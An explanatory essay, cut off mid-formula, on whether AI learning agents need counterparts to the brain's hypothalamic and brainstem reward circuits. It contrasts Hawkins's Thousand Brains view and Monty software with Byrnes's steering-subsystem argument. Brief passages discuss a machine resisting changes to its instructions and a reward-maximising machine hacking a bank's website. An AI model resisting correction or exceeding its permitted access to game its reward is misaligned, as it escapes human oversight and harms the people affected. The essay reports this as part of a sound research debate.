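# Whether learning agents need the brain's subcortical reward systems

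## What the reward circuits do and what is in dispute

Subcortical reward circuits are the brain circuits below the cortex that make some things good or bad for an animal before it has learned anything. Most of them are in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that monitors the body's needs, and in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. The cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet, and it does much of the learning behind language, planning and science. Researchers who study artificial learning agents, programs that get better at acting through experience, disagree about whether such agents need a counterpart to these circuits and whether a counterpart would make them safer or more dangerous.

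### How a hungry mouse learns where the food is

Suppose someone puts a hungry mouse into an enclosure it has never seen, with seeds behind a block in the far corner. On the first day the mouse wanders until it finds the seeds by chance. A few days later it runs straight to the block. Its genes could contain a rule that food in the mouth of a hungry animal is good, but they could not have contained anything about that block, so the mouse had to learn that the seeds were behind it.

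Several parts of the brain contribute to learning from reward. The cortex learns to recognise places and cues. The striatum, a large subcortical mass of neurons, learns which actions tend to lead to reward; it uses the reward signal but does not produce it. The hypothalamus detects when the body is short of energy. Dopamine neurons, a small population at the top of the brainstem, release dopamine into the striatum and the frontal cortex.

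*Five Breakthroughs* (Bennett, 2021) proposes how these parts fit together. Neurons in the hypothalamus that respond to good things excite the dopamine neurons, and neurons that respond to bad things inhibit them. Dopamine allows the connections from cortex to striatum to strengthen, so that whatever led up to the food becomes more likely next time. The striatum and its neighbours (together, the basal ganglia) come to predict the dopamine and send back an inhibitory signal that cancels the predicted part, leaving only the unexpected part. Bennett offers this as a first approximation of how the earliest vertebrates learned, but the mouse has inherited every part in it.

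Some innate circuits produce behaviour without learning. *Resynthesizing Behavior Through Phylogenetic Refinement* (Cisek, 2019) reviews experiments on the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem of rodents. Stimulating the part that receives input from above the animal produces defensive movements, and stimulating the part that receives input from near the ground produces approach. This arrangement suits a mouse because predators often come from above and food is near the ground, and a mouse that had to learn these responses by trial and error might be killed first. The dispute over artificial agents is mostly about the innate circuits' other function, supplying the signal that learning depends on.

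### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward which actions to take. At each moment the agent is in some *state* (for the mouse, where it is and what it can smell) and picks an *action*, such as turning left. It then enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a single number r, which may be zero or negative. The reward function is the rule that assigns this number. An innate drive is a built-in component of that rule, such as "food is good when hungry".

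The agent seeks reward over the long run, so it needs to estimate each state's *value*. This is the sum of the rewards the agent can expect from that state onward, with later rewards counting for less.

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E stands for the expected, or average, amount, and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1. A corner with seeds has a high value before the mouse has eaten any.

An agent could learn values by waiting for the end of each outing and adding up what it got, but it would then have to remember which of its earlier estimates to correct. In the early 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought a shortcut, temporal difference learning, into psychology and biology. If the estimates are right, the value of a state equals, on average, the reward on leaving it plus the discounted value of the next state. Any mismatch is therefore a sign of a bad estimate, and it is available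 at once. The mismatch is the reward prediction error, written δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent has just left and s′ the one it has just entered. Say the mouse is at a junction that it values at 2. It turns left, finds no food (r = 0), and comes within sight of the block, a state it values at 5. With γ at 0.9, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so the junction was better than the mouse had estimated. The agent multiplies this error by a learning rate and adds the result to its old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.2, the junction's value rises from 2 to 2.5. On the next identical run the error is 2.0 and the value rises to 2.9. With further runs the value approaches 4.5, where the error would be zero. In this way, value spreads backwards from the seeds along the route to them.

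How rewarding something is also depends on the state of the body. In a common experiment, a mouse learns that two levers deliver two different foods, then eats its fill of one of them. When it gets the levers back, it usually goes straight to the one for the other food. Some researchers have read this as a sign of model-based learning, in which the animal simulates possible actions in a world model, its learned picture of how its surroundings behave, before acting. Bennett disagrees, because a model-free learner, which stores only how much reward each action has brought in each state, would behave the same way if its hunger were part of the state.

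### What the dopamine recordings added

Temporal difference learning began as an algorithm inspired by animal behaviour, and in the 1990s it turned out to match a signal in the brain. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared the algorithm's equation with recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired the burst after the light and no longer after the juice. If no juice followed the light, firing fell well below its resting rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

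The equation predicts all of these responses. Let the juice be worth 1 and ignore discounting. An untrained monkey expects nothing, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 at the juice. In a trained monkey, the light raises the expected value from 0 to 1, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the light. At the juice, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, whereas a pleasure signal would still appear there. If the juice never comes, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

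Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, recorded the same kinds of neuron while monkeys were still learning which pictures went with juice, and the firing again tracked the error. Other experiments suggest that dopamine drives learning, which recordings alone cannot show. Rats will press a bar to stimulate pathways associated with dopamine neurons, often in preference to food or sex, and animals on drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for a food pellet.

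The match is not perfect. Schultz and colleagues report that 55 to 80 percent of dopamine neurons respond in this way, and that new stimuli also activate these neurons for the first few presentations, with or without a reward. Cisek cites the suggestion that dopamine originally switched an animal between feeding where it was and searching elsewhere, and that its role in reinforcement developed later.

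The equation describes how a learner uses r but not where r comes from, which is what matters for the dispute over artificial agents. Schultz and colleagues assume that a measure of reward reaches the dopamine neurons, and they note that in engineered systems the design goals play this part. In an animal, evolution must have provided it. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, identify the source as the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a neighbouring region called the pallidum, which in their view together amount to the organism's reward function. The contents they list range from pain, thirst and itch to loneliness and embarrassment.

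### Two ways of dividing the brain

Jeff Hawkins, a handheld-computer entrepreneur who founded a neuroscience institute, divides the brain into old and new parts in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), whose opening chapter is titled "Old Brain—New Brain". The new brain is the neocortex, the six-layered cortex that only mammals have, and the old brain is everything else. The neocortex makes up about 70 percent of the brain's volume, according to the South China Morning Post's *In A Thousand Brains, Jeff Hawkins presents his theory of intelligence*. In a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes, Hawkins writes that the neocortex lets people devote themselves to mathematics or music "in defiance of the old brain's genetic urging" to fight rivals and pursue mates.

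This vocabulary descends, awkwardly, from the triune brain theory of the neuroscientist Paul MacLean. He held that the human forebrain contains three formations, inherited in turn from reptiles, early mammals and recent mammals, and likened them to "three interconnected biological computers". In the popular version, a reptilian brain handles basic behaviour, a limbic system adds emotion, and the cortex, which evolved last, adds reason.

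Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022) explain in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* why neuroscientists have abandoned the triune model. Evolution changed the proportions of basic regions that all vertebrates share rather than adding layers one after another, much as an elephant's trunk is a modified snout rather than a new organ. The lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors diverged from ours about 520 million years ago, supports this account. According to Cisek, its basal ganglia match those of other vertebrates in all the detail studied so far, and it has a pallium, the tissue that becomes the cortex in mammals. The supposed layers also don't work separately. An emotional response involves the cortex and brainstem as well as the limbic system, and the hippocampus, though classified as limbic, is mainly involved in memory.

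Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also rejects MacLean's theory but still divides the brain in two. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes's series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), separates the parts that learn from scratch from those that don't. A part learns from scratch if its early outputs help the animal no more than chance would and become useful only through learning within the animal's life. "Learning from scratch" in the brain, an instalment of the series, assigns the cortex and striatum (about 80 percent of human brain volume) and the cerebellum (about 10 percent) to this learning subsystem, which totals more than 90 percent. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which work from birth, form most of the steering subsystem, which sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

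Even in a system that learns from scratch, the genes specify the learning rules and the large-scale wiring. Learning from scratch is also compatible with innate behaviour that needs practice. For example, a bird could be born able to judge a good song and then learn to sing one by trial and error. The steering subsystem can also change with experience, within limits. Rats that repeatedly run dangerously short of salt develop a stronger baseline appetite for it, through a circuit in the hypothalamus, but this is closer to adjusting a setting than to acquiring knowledge.

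Byrnes acknowledges that the 90 percent figure is an estimate that depends on a hypothesis. Some of the supporting evidence comes from newborns. If the cortex starts out useless, whatever a newborn does well without having learned it must come from elsewhere, and some developmental researchers do hold that the cortex has no control over an infant's movements at birth. This evidence is hard to interpret because researchers still disagree, after decades, about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, and because even a newborn's brain may already have been learning in the womb. Byrnes also cites the similarity of the cortex across its regions as support.

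The collapse of the triune theory does little harm to this second division, which doesn't depend on which part came first. Chen and Macosko, who adopt it, say that the sensible dividing line is computational, not evolutionary. The ancestor of all vertebrates had both a pallium that learned and a hypothalamus that steered, and even fruit flies have a learning centre, the mushroom body. Nor do Chen and Macosko separate noble motives from base ones, since they count compassion and curiosity as innate drives alongside hunger. The evidence against independent parts is a more serious challenge. Steffen and colleagues deny that the brain contains purely emotional circuits, an objection that applies to any account of the steering subsystem as a self-contained set of emotions. The functional division requires only that the innate part of the reward signal originates mainly in certain places, however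 much those places interact with the cortex.

Hawkins places the striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum in the old brain, while Byrnes places them in the learning subsystem. By the volumes above, the two divisions classify roughly a fifth of the brain differently. Taken literally, a plan to build the new brain without the old would leave out several learning systems along with hunger and fear. The substantive dispute is about the hypothalamus and brainstem.

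### Three questions and three kinds of copying

People who argue about whether machines should have such circuits are often arguing about different questions. One is whether an agent that starts out knowing nothing can become capable without built-in drives. Another is whether those drives are what would set a capable machine against people. The third is whether drives like those behind human sympathy and guilt could make a machine care what happens to anyone. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone might think that no agent learns anything useful without a reward function and also that every reward function so far devised is a hazard. Evidence that an agent can learn without hunger would not show that hunger is dangerous or that sympathy is unnecessary.

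"Having a counterpart" is also ambiguous. An engineer could copy the anatomy by reproducing the cell groups of the hypothalamus and their connections. A looser aim is to copy the function, so that the machine responds to company or injury roughly as the human circuits do, by any convenient mechanism. Or the engineer could invent a drive that no animal has. Chen and Macosko use the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself superhuman chess. It has nothing resembling a hypothalamus, but it has a built-in reward function that gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, and it develops all of its strategy from that reward.

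Hawkins thinks intelligent machines should follow the principles of the neocortex and do without the old brain's drives. Byrnes holds that a brain-like machine's code will have a slot for a reward function whether or not anyone has thought about it, and that nobody yet knows what reward function would make the machine care about human welfare. Some researchers, including Byrnes, look to human social instincts as a possible model for one. Proponents of active inference, the theory that animals act to reduce errors in their predictions, think prediction can replace reward. Others would have machines learn their goals by imitating people.

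## The case for leaving the reward circuits out

Jeff Hawkins argues that the drives people fear in an intelligent machine come from brain structures that its designers don't need to copy. He also thinks these structures would be harder to copy than the neocortex, so leaving them out would make the machine safer and easier to build.

### A model of the world is like a map

Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Jeff Hawkins*, 2021), he compared this to an architect's model of a house, which people can use to work out the view from the garden or the distance from the garage to the pool before the house is built. The brain's model also includes how things behave. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar water bottle expects the cap to turn and to make a small noise as the seal breaks. If the cap turns the wrong way,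 the surprise shows that the model is wrong, and the brain corrects it.

In a 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, Hawkins argued that the neocortex has no desires or goals of its own, although it can work out how to reach a goal that comes from elsewhere. On this view, it is like a detailed, accurate map, which people can use to find a hospital or to plan a raid on a town but which has no destination. He attributed emotion and aggression to other parts of the brain, such as the amygdala, a structure below the cortex that takes part in fight-or-flight reactions. His team is not reproducing those parts and does not want to.

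In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins illustrates the division of labour with a hungry animal. Older brain areas register the hunger. The neocortex has learned two nearby places where there was food in the past, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live, and it represents both without preferring either. The older areas associate tigers with danger, so when the animal considers crossing the field, they release hormones and other chemicals that steer it away from that plan. A machine with only an equivalent of the neocortex would have both routes in its model and no reason to take either.

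Hawkins told Fridman that evolution gave us the wish to stay alive, just as it gave us the fear of tigers. The hummingbird in his garden has the same wish, he said, so it cannot be a product of high intelligence. Fridman suggested that a sense of mortality might help a machine get things done, and that a machine might come to see itself as an agent because doing so was useful. Hawkins replied that understanding the world does not by itself produce a wish to keep living. An intelligent car could learn its owner's habits, he said, but it would not one day decide that it had better things to do. He thought that was as impossible as a computer adding a register (a small store inside the processor) to its own hardware.

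The comparison with a register fits the learning algorithm, which stays as its designers wrote it. It fits the results of learning less well, because nobody chooses those in advance. Hawkins replies that what the machine learns will be a model, and that making a model more detailed doesn't give the machine a motive.

Hawkins also does not think that giving such a machine a goal would make it dangerous. In his book's chapter on existential risks, he considers the fear that a machine might pursue a harmful goal and resist every attempt to stop it, and he argues that this fear rests on two improbable assumptions. The first is that the machine would accept its first instruction and ignore all later ones, and he sees no reason why anyone would design it that way. The second is that it would take control of most of the world's communications, production and transport. Byrnes disagrees, arguing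 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist having its instructions changed.

### The survival instinct as a product of evolution

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun reach much the same conclusion without any claim about the neocortex. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, their 2019 essay in Scientific American, defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, so intelligence does not itself supply the goal. Natural selection built the goals of surviving and reproducing into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun expect them to have no survival instinct and to serve whatever goals people set.

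Zador and LeCun argue that many people expect a clever machine to want power because they generalise from primates. Among our often violent ancestors, intelligence helped individuals to gain social dominance, and dominance helped them to reproduce, so intelligence and the drive for dominance now seem inseparable. In other intelligent animals, the two do not always go together. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, whereas males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is more closely associated with testosterone than with intelligence.

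The elephants are the most useful part of this evidence because comparing males and females of one species holds intelligence roughly constant. A handful of chosen species can show that intelligence is not enough to produce a drive to dominate, but not that only evolution can produce one. A machine without inherited instincts might still seek power for some other reason.

Zador and LeCun expect armies to use AI as a weapon, cite a prediction that 47 percent of American jobs may eventually disappear, and think AI may widen inequality. But even in the worst case, they expect the machines to remain under human command, so people would be to blame for the results.

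### One circuit, many copies

If a machine needs only the neocortex, the difficulty of building it depends on how complicated the neocortex is. The neocortex is a sheet about the size of a large dinner napkin and two or three millimetres thick. It contains billions of neurons of many types, and its regions handle tasks as different as vision and language. Hawkins believes that most of this complexity comes from learning, and that the learning algorithm is simple enough for engineers to understand and write down.

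Hawkins builds on the work of Vernon Mountcastle, a twentieth-century neuroscientist who noticed that regions of the neocortex with different functions have remarkably similar circuitry. Mountcastle proposed that the human neocortex grew large by repeating one basic element. Hawkins identifies this element with the cortical column, a patch about a millimetre across containing roughly 50,000 to 100,000 neurons. He estimates that a person has about 150,000 columns. A column in a visual region receives input from a small part of the retina, and a column in a touch region from a small patch of skin, but he thinks both run the same algorithm. If he is right, anyone who worked out that algorithm could write it once and copy it for each column.

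Hawkins's evidence begins with the similarity of circuits across the cortex. There are exceptions, such as extra machinery in the visual cortex of monkeys and humans that dogs, cats and rats lack. Since those animals can still see, Hawkins treats the extra machinery as a refinement of the common design. When Jim Rutt, the interviewer, suggested that most neuroscientists accept only a weaker form of uniformity, Hawkins agreed that there was a grey area and said he preferred to begin with what the regions share. Similar wiring is only indirect evidence of a shared algorithm, because small differences in wiring could greatly change what a circuit computes.

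The neocortex of our ancestors expanded within a few million years. Hawkins also argues that this was too little time for many complex abilities to evolve one by one, but enough for evolution to produce more copies of something that already existed. People's ability to write computer programs supports this view, since no ancestor gained anything from a talent for programming. The cerebellum also expanded greatly in humans, which is consistent with growth by copying but weakens any suggestion that the neocortex alone grew this way.

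The most direct evidence comes from blind people, in whom regions that would normally process vision often process touch or hearing instead. This evidence concerns what the tissue does, not just how it looks. If genes had given the visual cortex a program specialized for seeing, it should be of little use for anything else. The finding fits a general learning algorithm that works on whatever input it gets, although it does not establish that every region uses exactly the same algorithm.

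The hypothalamus and brainstem, which Hawkins would leave out, contain many small groups of cells with different jobs, so they offer no single algorithm to reuse. Evolution has fitted these groups to each species' way of life. A mouse, for example, benefits from circuits that make it defend itself against whatever approaches from above, but a robot building shelters on Mars, one of Hawkins's favourite examples, has no predators to avoid or young to feed. By contrast, he expects the cortical algorithm to work just as well in machines with laser rangefinders or infrared cameras, because it already works in mammals with very different bodies and senses.

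This is a strong argument against copying the anatomy of the older structures, and a good one against copying all their functions. It is weaker against a drive that engineers invent for the machine's own job, since such a drive might take only a few lines of code.

### How Monty learns objects

Since 2024 a non-profit organisation, the Thousand Brains Project, has been turning the theory into software. The work began at Numenta, a company that Hawkins founded, and the first system, Monty, is named after Mountcastle. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes the design. Its central component is the *learning module*, the software equivalent of a cortical column. *Sensor modules* translate the input from a camera or touch sensor into messages in a common format, which give a feature's identity, location and orientation. Because all learning modules use this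 format, engineers can connect them to each other or to new kinds of sensor without redesigning them.

Suppose a single touch sensor moves over a coffee mug. The learning module stores each feature at its location in a *reference frame*, a set of coordinates attached to the mug, so its model of the mug is a small map. Later the sensor touches an unidentified object and detects a smooth curve. This could be the side of the mug, a bowl or a ball, in any of several orientations, and the module keeps all of these as hypotheses. The sensor then moves two centimetres to the left. For each hypothesis, the module calculates where on the object the sensor should now be and what it should find there. If the sensor touches a handle, the evidence for the mug rises and the evidence for the ball falls.

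Identifying an object with one sensor may take many movements. With five sensors, like five fingertips, five modules can share their hypotheses and identify it sooner, which Hawkins calls voting. According to Viviane Clay, who directs the project, Monty can recognise an object from new viewpoints and despite noise after one pass around it with a touch sensor, or after 14 camera views from different angles.

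Monty receives no reward in this procedure. It learns and recognises objects by comparing what a sensor finds with what the model predicted. The resulting error concerns only what is there, unlike the reward prediction error of temporal difference learning, which concerns how good things have turned out. The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* maintains that mammals also learn their models of the world without reward signals, citing Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in the 1940s.

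Monty still needs rules for choosing its movements, called *policies*. Its designers have supplied several, and most work without any learned model.

- In a random walk, the sensor makes small movements in random directions.
- In a spiral scan, the sensor sweeps systematically over an object, which is useful while Monty is learning it.
- In curvature-following, a touch sensor traces the lines along which a surface bends, such as the rim of a mug.
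- In hypothesis-testing, which relies on object models that Monty has already learned, a learning module compares its leading hypotheses and sends the sensor to a place where they predict different things. If the object could be a mug or a handleless cup, the sensor goes to where the handle would be.

Monty's designers have given it an innate counterpart to the circuits that let an animal act usefully without learning, but no counterpart to the circuits that supply reward.

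Monty's results are encouraging but narrow. According to Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 3*, project researcher Niels Leadholm showed in an October 2025 talk that the system needs far less data and computation than deep learning and copes well with unfamiliar conditions and with learning new objects one after another. This supports the claim that a machine can learn the shapes of objects without reward. It gives weaker support to the larger claim that such a machine could pursue long projects once given a goal, because work on Monty has mostly concerned perception. In the 2025 interview, Clay said the team was not yet doing much with manipulating objects and still planned to add the ability to learn how objects behave.

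### Where Monty's goals would come from

In 2025 xiaowenhao, a newcomer to the project's forum, noted in *Does Monty Need a Motivation to Drive Model Learning?* that Monty had no explicit motivation. In Hawkins's theory the old brain provides motivation, so xiaowenhao wondered whether Monty would need a substitute to guide its learning.

Leadholm answered that Monty currently moves to recognise or learn objects, and that an experiment typically ends once Monty recognises the object. Without any outside drive, a learning module's default motivation is arguably to predict what it is sensing and to learn more when it fails. He expected something like this to remain in later versions.

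For anything more ambitious, the project relies on *goal states*, which are descriptions of how some part of the world should be that one module sends to another. In Leadholm's example, a module with a model of coffee machines receives the goal state "brewed coffee is in the machine". It uses its model to work out what has to happen first, perhaps that there must be water in the tank, and sends further goal states to the relevant modules or commands directly to the motor system. Each module needs to model only its own objects, but together they could carry out a long plan that no single module represents in full. In 2025 this system was still mostly planned, and the team was working on the hierarchy that would carry goal states downwards.

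A chain of goals like this needs a first goal. In Leadholm's example, the coffee goal comes from a module that is trying to reduce the agent's mental fatigue, but that goal also needs a reason. Clay and colleagues' coffee example begins with an innate requirement. Leadholm thought that in the brain the top goal probably comes from old-brain structures such as the hypothalamus and basal ganglia. He suggested that in Monty an external source, such as a human programmer, might set it instead, taking over part of the hypothalamus's role.

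The project includes some functions that Hawkins assigns to the old brain, such as those of the hippocampus. According to the FAQ, cortical columns evolved from the hippocampus's way of mapping space, so learning modules already perform its main functions. A high-level module that learned especially fast could supply the rest. This partly answers the complaint that a literal copy of the neocortex would lack several of the brain's learning systems. The team is willing to borrow learning mechanisms from both the old brain and the neocortex, and mainly leaves out the source of motivation.

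Reinforcement learning has a small place in these plans. The FAQ gives the example of learning to ride a bicycle. Trial and error works well for the fine adjustments that keep a rider upright, but a child who relied on it alone, with no demonstration and no idea what pedals were for, might need thousands of years of random movement to make the bicycle go forward. The FAQ therefore reserves reinforcement learning for a possible later role in "model-free, sub-cortical processing", meaning skilled movements that need no planning. Planning would depend on the learned models, and so would working out what caused a success. If someone hums a tune while flipping a switch, and a door opens to reveal a prize, a causal model lets them credit the switch and not the tune.

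Both examples still contain a reward, since the bicycle's forward movement and the prize behind the door each count as success. A good model reduces the number of rewards a learner needs, but it does not determine which outcomes count as successes. If the project adds reinforcement learning for skilled movement, somebody will have to write a reward function, however modest.

The Thousand Brains Project's plans for 2026 did not address where the top goals would come from. The project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), a talk by Hawkins, set out three aims: a larger community, an easier platform and new capabilities. The videos it had released by mid-April 2026 dealt with scenes containing several objects, a link to the physics simulator MuJoCo, and medical ultrasound. Clay suggests that where no expert is available, the software could show an untrained person how to move the ultrasound probe and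 explain what it had found. This use suits the project's philosophy well, because the software would model what is being scanned for a person who already has a goal.

### Intelligence that outlives its drives

Hawkins dislikes the old brain's urges for reasons beyond safety. In the last part of *A Thousand Brains*, which includes a chapter titled "Genes Versus Knowledge", he asks whether humanity should try to preserve its biology or its knowledge, and he sides with knowledge.

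Hawkins's reasoning is partly practical. The Earth will eventually become uninhabitable, people may wreck their civilisation long before then, and human bodies are badly suited to living anywhere else. Machines that understood the world as people do, but without human bodies, could travel where people cannot and take human knowledge with them. Hawkins compares them to children, who carry something of their parents forward without being copies of them. He does not want humanity to die out, but he told Fridman that if the two of them were the last people alive, he would feel better knowing that such machines had already left the planet.

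His own account raises two difficulties. He told Fridman that evolution is also why people love one another and care for their children, which he called good things. A machine without evolved drives would lack these as well as aggression. It would also have no wish to explore. By the map argument, a model of the galaxy gives no one a reason to visit it, so the travelling machines would need a goal from their makers. That goal would have to keep working after nobody was left to correct it.

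### What the designer has to supply

Hawkins granted to Fridman that a neocortex alone, without some motivation, might do nothing at all. A working system also needs a physical or virtual body, some goals, and some built-in knowledge of what it should not do. Modern cars already have a simple version of that knowledge. They respond to the driver's pedals until their sensors detect an imminent collision, and then they brake regardless, because engineers designed them to.

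He has other worries about AI. He expects people to misuse it, and he considers self-replication so dangerous that nobody should ever build a self-replicating system, intelligent or not. A virus can kill millions of people without any intelligence. But he denies that intelligence adds a danger of its own. He told Rutt that someone has to assign the machine its goals, and do it carefully, and he holds everyone who uses the technology responsible for applying it properly.

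Some goals need more careful specification than others. "Brewed coffee is in the machine" describes the condition of one object, and Monty's messages are well suited to describing objects. Hawkins's robots on Mars would need an instruction that also covered which risks were worth taking for the habitat and when to give up. In an animal, hunger, pain and fear guide many such decisions without anyone having to foresee them. A designer who leaves out those drives has to provide another way to make these decisions.

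## The case that a learner needs built-in drives

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that the neocortex has no goals of its own, but he draws the opposite conclusion. If the neocortex supplies no goals, every human goal must come from somewhere else, including admirable ones such as wanting to know how the universe began. In *Two subsystems*, an instalment of the series that he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes finds support for this in Hawkins's own book, which identifies "we" with the neocortex's model of the world and describes us as trapped in a body that the old brain largely controls, imagining a better future that the old brain could ruin. Byrnes argues that a model without goals of its own could not prefer one future to another, so the wish for a better future also comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem, as hunger does. He adds that the safety of a neocortex alone is irrelevant, because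 nobody plans to build one and leave it idle.

Byrnes makes a similar point about software in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026). MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, plans its moves with a learned world model. Byrnes says it would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. MuZero is not quite a fair test of Hawkins's view, because its model learns only what helps it predict rewards and good moves, whereas Monty learns the shapes of objects without any reward. But Monty moves usefully only because its designers wrote policies for it.

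### Before exploring pays off

A program designed to invent a better solar cell wouldn't need built-in curiosity once it knew a good deal of chemistry. It would look for surprising results because it had learned that following them up tends to lead to better cells. But on its first day, it would know nothing about chemistry, people or itself, so it couldn't tell that reading or listening to speech would help.

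Suppose the program gets a reward only for a better solar cell, and its estimate of every state's value starts at zero. Until it invents a better cell by accident, its reward prediction error is always δ = 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimates don't change. A built-in drive, such as a small reward for each surprise, gives it errors to learn from straight away.

Byrnes therefore expects a learner that starts from scratch to need a curiosity drive early in training, though its designers could probably switch the drive off later. Curiosity affects whether the learner seeks out situations where its predictions are likely to fail. Learning from prediction errors is not enough by itself, because a program can correct its model whenever a prediction fails without ever seeking out such situations.

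A program driven only by curiosity could also spend forever computing the patterns that a simple mathematical rule generates, or studying the shapes of clouds, and never learn about people or technology. Byrnes suspects that it would also need a drive to attend to certain things, such as speech. He cites evidence from newborns, including a 1991 paper by John Morton and Mark Johnson, that the human brainstem directs attention to faces. According to Byrnes, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly has cited the same paper to support the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. The two ideas are compatible because a cortex that knows nothing about faces can still learn about them if another part of the brain keeps pointing the eyes at them.

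Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, give a more general reason for built-in drives. Some features of the world matter greatly to an animal but barely show up in the statistics of what it sees. For example, the indigo bunting, a migratory bird, memorises the constellations before it leaves the nest and later navigates by them. A learner that only looked for regularities in its input would have no particular reason to study the stars at that age.

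Human hands are a similar case. They take up little of a baby's view, but they show what people are doing. Marblestone and colleagues describe a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman and others that learned to recognise hands without labelled examples.

1. A simple built-in detector picks out "mover" events, in which one thing sets another in motion. The mover is often a hand.
2. The program uses these moments as examples from which to learn what hands look like, and then recognises hands that are still.
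3. It also learns where hands tend to be in relation to the rest of the body. Appearance, position and motion now correct one another, and together they work better than the original detector.
4. With the help of a face detector, it assumes that people usually look towards hands, and so learns to judge where someone is looking.

The built-in part is simple enough that genes could plausibly specify it. The frog's retina contains a circuit that detects something like a bug, and babies are drawn from birth to anything with two dark dots above a line. Ullman's model shows that a crude innate signal can start much more sophisticated learning. It doesn't show that babies learn this way, which psychologists were still investigating in 2016, or that a machine with far more data than a baby would need the same help. A signal like this can also work as a label or a guide to attention instead of a reward.

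### What kinds of drive an engineer might build

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem into three categories. Category A contains whatever a learner needs to become generally intelligent. His candidates are curiosity, attention to people and language, and some of the signals that help organise the learning subsystem, for instance by sending reward to some parts and not others. He puts a question mark against each and says there may be others he hasn't thought of.

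Category B contains every other drive in a typical human being, including hunger, pain, disgust, awe, the fear of spiders, and the social instincts behind love, guilt and the sense of fairness. Category C contains drives that people don't have but an engineer might invent, such as a reward for raising a company's bank balance or designing a better solar cell. A drive to do whatever the machine's supervisor wants would also belong in category C, but nobody knows how to write one.

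The boundary between A and B determines whether a capable machine would automatically have anything like a conscience. Byrnes puts the social instincts in B mainly because people whose social drives differ greatly from the usual ones can still be generally intelligent. He has known high-functioning sociopaths who understood science and language and carried out elaborate plans. He also mentions autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and feels almost no negative social emotions.

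This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on the typical human mixture of social drives, but weaker evidence that it needs none of them. Byrnes grants that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. They also grew up among people who talked to them and taught them, and their interest in other people, even if manipulative, may have helped them learn. If so, part of what looks like category B belongs in A.

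Byrnes expects developers to build categories A and C by default. For A, this is partly true by definition, because anyone who builds a generally intelligent machine must have included whatever it needed. He also thinks A would be fairly easy to build. Researchers have studied curiosity in machines for years. A drive to attend to speech requires little more than a program that can tell speech from other sounds, and such programs already exist.

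Byrnes expects C because it is the obvious thing to do. A machine-learning researcher asked to build a program that increases a bank balance by reinforcement learning would almost certainly put the bank balance in the reward function. Present practice supports his view. AlphaZero was rewarded for winning. In the December 2025 interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Patel described how companies train language models by strengthening whatever a model did on the way to passing a software test or solving a mathematics problem. Animals have no innate drive to pass software tests. Byrnes thinks the bank-balance drive would work well until the machine became clever enough to borrow the money or break into the bank's website.

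Category B would take deliberate effort, because someone would have to work out how the human drives operate and then persuade developers to include them. Byrnes thinks that most developers will postpone this work because they can build a capable machine without it, and that the circuits may be too complicated to understand in time. The lack of knowledge looks like the bigger obstacle. A company that sells an assistant has commercial reasons to want it to be considerate, but its engineers would still need to work out how to write consideration into a reward function.

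### How a bodily need becomes a reward

Hunger is one of the few drives for which there is a worked-out formula. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body's set points, the levels of temperature, glucose, water and so on that an animal has to stay close to. They define reward as the amount by which an event brings the body closer to its set point:

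r = D(before) − D(after)

D is the distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 3. An animal at level 6 is 4 away from the set point before the meal and 1 away after it, so the meal gives a reward of 4 − 1 = +3. An animal at level 9 starts 1 away and ends at level 12, which is 2 away, so the same meal gives a reward of 1 − 2 = −1 and the animal would do better not to eat it.

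Simple distance is too crude for some purposes, because it gives an animal at level 4 the same +3 as an animal at level 6, although the first is hungrier. The full formula covers several needs at once and has two adjustable exponents:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

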